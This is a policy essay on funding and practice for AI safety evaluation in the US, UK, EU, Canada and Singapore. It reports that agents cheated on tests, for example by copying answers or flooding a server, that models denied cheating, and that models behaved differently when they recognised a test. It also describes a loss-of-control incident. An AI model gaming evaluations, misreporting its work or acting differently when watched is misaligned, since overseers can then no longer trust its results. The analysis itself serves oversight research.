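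AI agents can also cheat on evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the centre's old test records for cases where an agent had solved a task in a way that invalidated the measurement. They divide these into solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. GPT-5 searched the web for walkthroughs of hacking puzzles and copied the answers. GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server through a particular software flaw, but flooded it with random data.

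Successful cheating appeared in at least 4.8% of the records on one cybersecurity benchmark and 0.1–0.3% on the others. Failed attempts were much more common, according to CAISI's longer account. Hamin and Edelman suggest using AI tools to help read each test's records, closing loopholes, and stating the rules in the prompt.

A difference of a few per cent would rarely change a buyer's decision. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the cheating may matter more than the score, because flooding a server is a real form of attack and an agent that breaks the rules to pass a test might also break them at work.

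### Uplift studies

Uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people do a task. Exam results don't show this, because a model can pass a biology exam and still be of little use to a would-be poisoner, who may not know what to ask or how to act on the answer. In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare the results. Asking volunteers to make a pathogen would be unethical, so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

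Suppose 15 of 75 people succeed without AI and 24 of 75 succeed with it. The uplift is the difference between the two rates:

32% − 20% = 12 percentage points

With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the result is consistent with AI giving no help at all or more than doubling the success rate. A larger trial would narrow the margin, but it would cost more and take longer, and developers might release a stronger model before it ended.

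Finding a comparison group that works without AI is also becoming difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on programmers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Programmers increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the experiment probably understated the benefit. A similar bias in a biosecurity study would make a model look safer than it is.

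For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomized controlled trials of this kind and found problems at every stage. They describe remedies such as shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that record which versions researchers used. Companies have little reason to fund shared tools like these.

### When the model recognises the test

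Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and better prompts and larger samples do not solve the problem it creates. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. In ordinary use, if it wrongly suspects a test 5% of the time, it will misbehave in 19% of cases. Running more tests would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

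Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may detect subtler clues that it is being tested. They can also examine the model's internal activations, as Anthropic did when it found that Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally that it might be in a test without mentioning this in its output. According to NIST, it is an open question when a model's reasoning and hidden activations give more reliable measurements than its output.

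### CAISSI's mandate, line by line

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for the centre. The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

| Duty | Main product | Relevance to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards | Research on measurement | Depends on the subject |
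| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Direct, especially for misuse |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Benchmarks for comparison | Mostly indirect |
| Look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' systems | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Some, mainly through sabotage |
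| Develop methods and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Any of the three | Depends on the test |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of international standards | None | None directly |

Under its national security duty, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not listed. "Such as" allows for other risks, but "demonstrable" could exclude one that researchers have mostly seen in artificial experiments. That reading of "demonstrable" became harder to defend after the Hugging Face incident.

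The centre's duty to search for "covert, malicious behavior" would suit research on deceptive models, but it covers only adversaries' systems. The mandate also describes the centre's work as covering commercial systems, which may exclude internal models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has urged NIST to address threats from agents that companies use internally, especially to automate AI research.

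The duty on foreign regulation creates a conflict of interest, because a centre that must argue against strict rules abroad has a reason to play down findings that might support them.

### What the centre has produced

The centre's security guidance now covers loss of control. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guide defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, breaching limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The definition excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions or backdoor. The Hugging Face incident seems to fit it closely.

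The guide recommends limiting communication between agents and using each computing system only once, which might have made the agents' improvised message board harder to run. It also recommends that companies watch for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, and that they expect agents to frequently find and exploit security flaws. All ten practices are voluntary, including notifying the government of incidents.

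| Output | Date | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Benchmarks for comparison and tests of dangerous capabilities |
| DualChem, with Scale AI | October 2026 | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Study of cheating by agents | December 2025 | Research on measurement |
| Draft guidance on automated benchmarks | Comments until March 2026 | Research on measurement |
| Draft guidance on measuring uplift | November 2026 | Research on measuring danger |
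| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | October 2026 | AI control |

The centre has done more on measurement than its competition duties would suggest. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027. An earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, deals with making tests valid and repeatable. According to NIST, the centre also has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI.

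The GLM-5.2 assessment is the hardest to classify. The centre puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, one that scores 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2's general ability in June 2026 was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

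Someone interested in competition would conclude from the assessment that China is about six months behind. A hospital's security team might care more about the four-month gap in cybersecurity, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards. The assessment is useful to both, but the request for more money emphasises competition.

### The money for 2026 and 2027

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the agency's AI budget for 2026 at $56 million, just above the $55 million minimum that Congress set. It puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million to expand the centre, so the remaining $1 million may be money the centre already had.

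NIST's documents give two figures for what the centre would get in 2027. The submission first adds $0.947 million for inflation to the 2026 total, and then a programme increase:

56.000 + 0.947 + 16.053 = $73.000 million

Only the last $16 million goes to the centre, raising its funding from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, start from the original $56 million, assign the whole $17 million increase to the centre, and get $28 million. Both versions have the same total for AI and differ only in where they count the money for inflation.

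| $ million | 2026 | 2027 request | House's first 2027 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |
| Whole agency without local projects | 1,183.9 | 853.9 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| AI work | 56.0 | 73.0 | Not listed |
| CAISSI | 11.0 | 27.0 or 28.0 | Not listed |

Much of the proposed 54% cut to NIST comes from ending the local projects. Excluding those projects, the cut is 28%. When Gates and Szakal presented the figures on June 16, both chambers were still working on their bills, and the slides included no Senate figure. The House's figure for the laboratories does not specify how much would go to AI. It is slightly below the request, so any increase for the centre would have to come from other laboratory work. The administration's own plan takes $52.9 million from basic measurement science and $4.5 million from cybersecurity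 and privacy.

Of the new $16 million, $11 million is for rapidly testing American and foreign AI systems' performance, vulnerabilities and security threats. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This money could pay for good measurement science or for tests of political bias. The new staff would include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence.

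### What the centre stopped publishing

The budget submission sets a target of eight published reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase, or four without it. But the centre could miss even the lower target if the reported order to halt public reports on the capabilities of leading models still stands. Hsiao (2026) described the order, which prompted Senator Budd's letter in June 2026, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

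*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, since the centre published its incident practices in October and its draft on uplift later in November. It also released the GLM-5.2 assessment, which included scores for several American models, on July 17, more than a month after the reported order. The centre seems to have stopped publishing test results on particular models, and by August Congress was asking why.

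Governments have a reasonable security case for withholding some results. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to decide which model to use and for what. Developers might also be less willing to share unreleased models if officials could publish embarrassing findings. These arguments are weaker for models such as GLM-5.2, because attackers can download and test these models themselves.

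Secrecy also does considerable harm to science. Outside researchers found flaws in several benchmarks only because evaluators published their methods and scores. If a secret test fails to bring out a model's full abilities, the few officials who see the result may not notice. Companies also have less reason to fix weaknesses that customers don't know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests by companies or by evaluators they choose. The government runs its own tests, so "entirely" is too strong, but the claim is closer to true for the public when the government keeps its results secret.

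The GLM-5.2 assessment is a sensible compromise because it gives scores and describes the methods but withholds the questions on biology and cyberattacks. For an unreleased model, the centre could also delay the report until the developer had fixed the worst problems.

Secrecy about the rules for testing is harder to justify. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some details might help an attacker, but the public could safely know who tests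 the models and what happens when one fails.

### Staff who report to the White House

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned a few months later, and since then the head of NIST has been acting director.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. ABC News later cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

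Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because officials who decide whether to restrict a model need test results quickly. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has altered any, but outsiders would struggle to detect changes while the results are secret. The centre could give the White House urgent findings first and still let NIST's scientists decide the conclusions of its reports.

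### The British institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the centre's annual budget, according to ABC News, and it still publishes results on named American models. It gave hacking puzzles to three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, including Mythos Preview, to see whether they would cheat. All five tried to, CyberScoop reported, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. The institute concluded that detecting cheating would probably require robust monitoring.

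This goes further than the American study of cheating, which searched old records of weaker models and mostly counted how often cheating had distorted a score. The British researchers also tested whether the models would admit to cheating, which matters more for loss of control. But the finding that every model tried to cheat does not show how often each one did, and hacking puzzles may encourage rule-breaking more than office work does.

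The two bodies have also run a joint project, and CAISI used the institute's free testing software, Inspect, for parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment. Using the same software makes their results easier to compare, and because it is public, other evaluators can check it for mistakes.

Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States, so its institute may find it easier to publish unwelcome results. But the institute needs those companies' cooperation to test models before release. If they stopped cooperating, it could test only the products they chose to sell.

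## Trustworthy AI funding in the European Union, Canada and elsewhere

The European Commission has stronger powers than the British institute, which can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). The office has hired outside specialists to help it test models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU also funds AI research under an older and much broader label, "trustworthy AI", and Canada's programme is similarly broad.

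### The seven requirements

In December 2018, an expert group set up by the European Commission published a draft definition of trustworthy AI, which drew more than 500 comments. The final version came out in April 2019 as the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which states that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting.

The group turned these principles into seven requirements, listed in Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The examples below illustrate how researchers might work on each one.

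| Requirement | Ordinary example | Possible link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A nurse can overrule a system that ranks patients by urgency | People can stop an agent that tries to keep running |
| Technical robustness and safety | A warehouse robot copes with poor light | A model resists attackers who want help with a weapon |
| Privacy and data governance | A chatbot does not repeat patients' records | Developers keep poisoned files out of the training data |
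| Transparency | A bank can explain why it refused a loan | Auditors can find a hidden aim |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | A hiring tool treats applicants alike | Very little |
| Environmental and societal wellbeing | A data centre uses less water | Any harm to society as a whole, in principle |
| Accountability | A customer can complain and get compensation | Developers report dangerous incidents |

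Of the seven requirements, oversight and robustness fit catastrophic-risk work best, because they clearly include AI control and adversarial robustness. But a researcher could meet all seven with projects like those in the middle column, so the definition allows work on catastrophic risk without requiring it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations, also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The list reads more like an engineering specification, and it has no separate entry for human oversight or the wellbeing of society. An American researcher studying how to shut down an AI agent that does not follow instructions would therefore probably have to present the work as part of "safe",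 whereas a European could cite a requirement directly.

### What European calls ask for

The EU has built research networks around the label "trustworthy AI". One of them, TAILOR, has a handbook with an entry on the EU's guidelines. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* credits the guidelines with setting the stage for trustworthy AI. A later network, ELSA, works on secure and safe AI. The European Commission also has newer funding for AI in science, including a pilot called RAISE, which is mainly meant to help researchers make discoveries with AI.

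In July 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids to develop trustworthy AI for health, energy and reconstruction. The health project is to improve cancer imaging, according to the European Commission's *AI for Public Good* (2025). An earlier call, which the funding directory DevelopmentAid reproduces, closed in May 2024. The winner was to deliver tested procedures and tools for checking AI products, training material for the national authorities that police the market, and advice on setting up permanent EU testing facilities.

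The table compares these two calls with the part of a 2025 AI Office tender that deals with loss of control. It uses the same counting rule as for AI Forge and the Alignment Project.

| Call | Would ordinary testing expose the failure? | Does anyone hide it? | Could one occurrence be very large? | Would a customer pay? | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cancer imaging | Usually | No | Rarely | Yes | Reliability |
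| Testing facilities for market authorities | Usually | Sometimes, the seller | Sometimes | Rarely | Mixed |
| Assessing loss of control | Rarely | Possibly, the model | Yes | Rarely | Mostly catastrophic risk |

The testing facilities have a better claim to public money than the imaging project, even though many of the faults they look for are ordinary. The imaging project matters, since a patient can die if a scanner misses a tumour, but hospitals can compare the system's readings with later diagnoses and have good reason to buy the more accurate product. Manufacturers will pay for inspections they need to pass, but they won't fund an inspector who might take their products off the market.

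### The AI Office's testing contracts

The AI Office split its tender into six parts, called lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total as €9.08 million, while *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a July 2025 listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, gave it as €9.33 million. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for putting digital technology into use. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that encouraged safety groups to bid, breaks down the smaller total.

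| Lot | Planned sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Cyberattacks | €2.00 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The first three lots closely match the usual accounts of AI catastrophe and make up about 62% of the total estimated value. The estimates predate the bidding, and the signed contracts may be worth less.

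Someone who helps organisations bid for EU contracts wrote the forum post, complaining that AI tenders usually went to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork but not the subject, because specialists did not apply. This time several specialists applied and won. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. The project will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

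In late 2025, METR and the research group Epoch AI won contracts to help address loss of control, The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reported. The Commission also hired EquiStamp, an American company that tests models for weaknesses. The sociotechnical lot went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, which brought in specialists such as Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The group's work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

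The contracts are small. If the loss-of-control work also lasts three years, €1.8 million is €600,000 a year, shared between at least two organisations. The whole tender would cost about €3 million a year, compared with the $11 million that CAISSI received in 2026. The AI Office also has its own staff, so these figures understate what Europe spends on testing. Even so, an uplift study with enough volunteers to give a clear answer could use up a large part of one lot.

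Private donors are already paying for some of the work. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a grant for the evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's manipulation consortium. It also describes $200,000 for Apart Research to run a six-month task force on the same subject, so that the office would have measurements before its new powers took effect. Philanthropists are paying for work that a regulator needs, which reverses the usual worry about additionality and suggests that the public contract was too small or too slow.

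### From a risk model to a test

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* sets out similar tasks for the contractors on the five risk lots. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to build a risk model, a description of how a particular harm could come about. They use this model to develop scenarios and thresholds, the levels at which a risk calls for action. They then create new evaluations that only the Commission can see, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for reporting results. The office can also order more complex studies, including uplift studies, and receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

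A made-up example shows why the risk model comes first. Suppose a novice must complete four steps to make a chemical weapon, with a 50% chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, the novice succeeds in

0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of attempts.

One AI model raises the chance of success at the third step to 90% but doesn't help with the others. Overall success rises to 0.5³ × 0.9, or about 11%. A second model raises the chance to 70% at every step, and overall success rises to 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A test of the third step alone would rank the first model as more dangerous, although the second gives the novice more than twice the chance of overall success. Evaluators need to know all the steps before they can choose what to test or where to set a threshold.

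The steps in a risk model are rarely independent in reality, and nobody knows the true percentages, so the model can make guesswork look precise. It still lets outsiders dispute a particular step, which is harder when an expert just declares a model safe. The new tests will be private, so outside researchers will be less able to find mistakes in them, as with CAISSI's secret results.

Loss of control is harder to divide into steps, because no one has seen a full example. According to procurement records reported by The Irish Times, it "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". Contractors will have to decide which warning signs matter. They might test whether an agent can copy itself to another server, or whether it behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching. An agent that passed both tests could still be dangerous in a way the risk model missed.

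### Testing with legal force

Under the AI Act, the results of these tests can lead the Commission to require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the availability of its model. Findings from research grants seldom have such consequences. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

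The AI Office's methods are less developed than its powers. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the models that pose the greatest risks. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. The contracts run until late 2028 or later, so the office may have to make its first decisions before its tools are finished.

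Martino Lena argues that access will not be enough. Developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that they made these choices. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing them. The contractors' thresholds could also help by giving the AI Office its own standard. A company that passed its own tests could then still have to explain why it failed the Commission's.

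An EU call for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, sought more than €30 billion of investment, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. That figure includes private money and pays for buildings and chips, so it doesn't indicate how much safety research the EU should fund. It does show that the testing contracts are a minor part of Europe's AI policy, even though they concern the most serious harm AI might do.

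### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and opened its AI safety institute later that year. The money supports a National Research Council programme on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security, as well as research across the country funded through CIFAR, which received C$27 million.

CIFAR's co-directors decided early to start with known current and emerging risks rather than the possible longer-term risk that highly intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. They also wanted safety and adoption to advance together. CIFAR describes the programme more broadly, saying it will address the "short- and long-term risks of frontier AI systems".

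The first awards followed the narrower version. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. Ten were one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers, which Brooks (2025) described in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Two larger networks received C$700,000 each, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. These awards account for the whole sum:

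10 × C$100,000 + 2 × C$700,000 = C$2.4 million

One network is working on AI systems' bias against speakers of some dialects, and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence. Together they received 58% of the money. Neither problem is likely to cause a catastrophe, although a forged recording could send an innocent person to prison.

The smaller grants were more varied. One project, led by Yoshua Bengio, looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKPGToday's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Others aim to detect foreign interference, stop models memorising private information, and align AI with human values, according to iNFOnews' article of the same title. Bengio's project and the one on human values seem the most relevant to catastrophic risk, and together they received C$200,000,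 or 8% of the year's awards. The share for catastrophic risk could be higher if work on the safety of autonomous systems also counts, or lower if the human values project mainly makes chatbots more polite.

Canada's approach changed in 2026, when CIFAR joined the Alignment Project and the federal AI strategy, released in June, promised the institute C$50 million. According to the Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*, the money is for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) describes these evaluations as an expansion of what the institute can do. It is unclear whether the C$50 million is on top of the sum announced in 2024.

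In the same strategy, Canada promised C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. This is more than twice what it plans to spend on its safety institute.

In October, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security, with a stronger focus on the most advanced models. They agreed to share information regularly and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). A month earlier, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations.

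These are clear signs that the Canadian government now takes loss of control more seriously than it did in its research programme in early 2025. They are weaker evidence about funding, because the partnership statement gives no budget and "exploring" coordinated evaluations does not commit anyone to running them. Canada may also find it hard to keep its evaluations transparent, because the two governments plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

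### Singapore and the other institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is more explicit about catastrophe than CIFAR was at first. In July 2026 it published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with a separate section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Other sections cover evaluations, effects on society, secure testing facilities, and ways to specify, build and verify AI systems. The subtitle uses the phrase "trustworthy, reliable and secure AI ecosystem", so the European label "trustworthy AI" can include research on loss of control.

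The consensus sets priorities but does not allocate money, so a government could endorse every section and fund only the ones that help local companies. Japan and South Korea opened their own AI safety institutes in 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Australia's institute has since contributed to the Alignment Project. Through such contributions, a country with a new institute can fund catastrophic-risk research without first building its own grant programme.

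### Should present harms come first?

There is a good case for programmes like CIFAR's. People already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, harms that Bengio and colleagues call well documented. A researcher studying dialect bias can find the people affected, measure how often a system fails them and check whether a remedy works, while someone studying hidden aims in AI models usually has to create a deceptive model first. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act before the evidence is available.

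The market does not solve all present harms either. If a telephone service misunderstands one caller in fifty because of their dialect, the company may decide that a better model for those customers is not worth the expense. A grant to help them could have higher additionality than one for a safety tool that every AI company already wants.

Supporters of catastrophic-risk research can cite Bengio and colleagues on the other half of the same dilemma, that waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Research takes time, so a funder that waits for the first disaster will start too late. The victims of a future catastrophe also cannot complain, sue or lobby for research now, as victims of present harms can.

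The size of the possible harm matters too. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover would be too much risk to accept for getting AI's benefits sooner. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which would justify a lot of research. But nobody can measure the real probability, and experts disagree about whether such outcomes are plausible. METR is also paid to study the danger, though it says that its AI Office contract is a small part of its income and that it takes no funding from AI companies.

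This reply is a strong argument for including catastrophic risk in a programme, but it gives little reason to stop work on dialects or forged evidence. CIFAR could fund both, since a third network on loss of control, the same size as the other two, would cost less than 3% of its original C$27 million.

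## How broad labels let funding drift between aims

Funding drifts when money raised for one aim moves towards another aim that fits the same label. A legislature that votes money to prevent catastrophes may end up paying for more accurate chatbots, and one that votes money for adoption may end up paying for research on deceptive models. CIFAR's awards on dialect bias and forged evidence were not drift, because its co-directors had decided to start with known risks.

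### Four causes of drift

Nobody has to lie for drift to happen. It has four common causes:

- The funder rewrites the purpose of an existing programme.
- Applicants give a new description to work they were already doing.
- Reviewers prefer projects whose results are easy to measure.
- Agencies count loosely related projects towards a spending target.

Relabelling by applicants is hard to detect because the new description is often true. A researcher who has spent years making image classifiers more reliable on blurred photographs can truthfully say that the work makes AI safer. The *Safetywashing* study warned that grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work this way.

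When an agency wrongly counts a project as safety research, this may not shift any money at first, since the project might have received the same grant under another heading. It does harm later if legislators see a large total for safety research and conclude that they have already approved enough funding.

### One call from text to annual report

Suppose a legislature approves $20 million because its members fear that advanced models could escape human control, and an agency then announces 20 grants of $1 million each for "safe and trustworthy AI". A sensible official might make either decision.

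| Step | What happens | What the agency could do instead | Money for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Officials welcome work on safety, robustness, fairness or transparency | Reserve a share for loss of control | Up to $20 million |
| Proposals | 100 teams apply, 20 of them with projects on loss of control | Ask how each project differs from the team's current work | $4 million if the panel chose at random |
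| Review | The panel favours results it can measure within two years | Compare projects only with others that have the same aim | $2 million |
| Awards | A manager persuades one team to study ordinary coding mistakes, which it can finish on time | Accept that some projects will fail | $1 million |
| Annual report | The agency adds a $5 million medical imaging centre and reports $25 million for AI safety | Report spending by main purpose | $1 million, or 4% of the reported total |

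The review step halves the money because the panel funds 10% of the proposals on loss of control and 22.5% of the others:

20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.225 = 2 + 18 = 20 grants

Reviewers can easily score a proposal to cut a medical chatbot's error rate from 10% to 5%. A careful reviewer might give lower marks to a proposal to search for hidden aims in an AI model, even if that subject matters more, because the team cannot say how it would know it had found them all.

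The biggest fall comes when the proposals arrive, because most people who work on "safe and trustworthy AI" do not work on loss of control. The panel could have funded all 20 relevant proposals, but only by accepting the worst of them. A narrow call therefore prevents this kind of drift but lowers the quality of the funded work somewhat, at least until more researchers enter the field.

### How much drift auditors found in nanotechnology

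Nanotechnology is one field where miscounting has been measured. It involves materials a few billionths of a metre across, which can have useful properties but might also harm people who inhale or absorb them. As with AI, the American government wanted to promote the technology while studying its dangers.

The US government reported spending $37.7 million in fiscal year 2006 on research mainly about nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment, or 3% of its $1.3 billion nanotechnology budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the claim in *Nanotechnology* (2008). Its staff examined all 119 projects at the five agencies responsible for 96% of the reported risk funding. They used abstracts and grant applications to judge the projects independently, then discussed the doubtful ones with agency officials.

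The auditors concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about risk. These accounted for about 18% of the money.

| Agency | Projects reported as risk research | Projects not mainly about risk | Money for those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 66 | 20 | $6.4 million of $21.1 million |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | 2 | $0.1 million of $4.3 million |
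| National Institutes of Health | 18 | 0 | $0 of $5.6 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | 0 | $0 of $3.6 million |
| NIST | 2 | 0 | $0 of $2.4 million |

Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to deal with some other danger. NSF funded better water filters and ways to clean contaminated soil, and the occupational safety institute funded sensors for toxic gases. An AI equivalent would be to report a project that uses a model to detect bank fraud as research on the dangers of models.

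GAO blamed the reporting categories. Until 2004, agencies could report such projects under a heading for environmental improvement. A new scheme removed that heading in 2005, after many of the projects had begun, so managers moved them to the closest remaining heading. The agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a large project between headings.

The total also left out 15 Food and Drug Administration projects on the possible health risks of nanomaterials, including whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin, because the agency had no research budget. The audit therefore shows that the published total was unreliable, but it provides little evidence about whether the government was spending enough.

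The auditors recommended better guidance, and the White House science office broadly agreed. In a later audit, GAO found that reported risk funding had more than doubled, from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. But the labelling had hardly improved, and for 18% of the 2010 projects GAO reviewed, it was still unclear whether they were mainly about risk.

Twenty of the 22 doubtful projects came from NSF, which had the broadest mission of the five agencies. This finding is more useful here than the 18% rate of mislabelling, which may not apply to AI safety funding. An auditor of AI research might reasonably start with NSF too, for example with its programme on safe learning systems.

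### Did the work change, or only the name?

A government that renames an institution may be changing its purpose or only its name. Between 2025 and 2026, Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of three bodies, one of which later changed its name again.

| Date | Old name | New name | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Yes, it became narrower |
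| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Partly |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | Partly, though it is early to judge |
| By October 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Not because of the new name |

The British government said its institute would no longer focus on bias or the spread of disinformation (Fortune, 2025), so researchers on those subjects lost a possible funder. But five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, which was much larger than its earlier grants for societal resilience. Dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name was therefore a misleading sign of where its money was going, because its funding for catastrophic-risk research grew.

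The first American change is harder to judge. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but kept the tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

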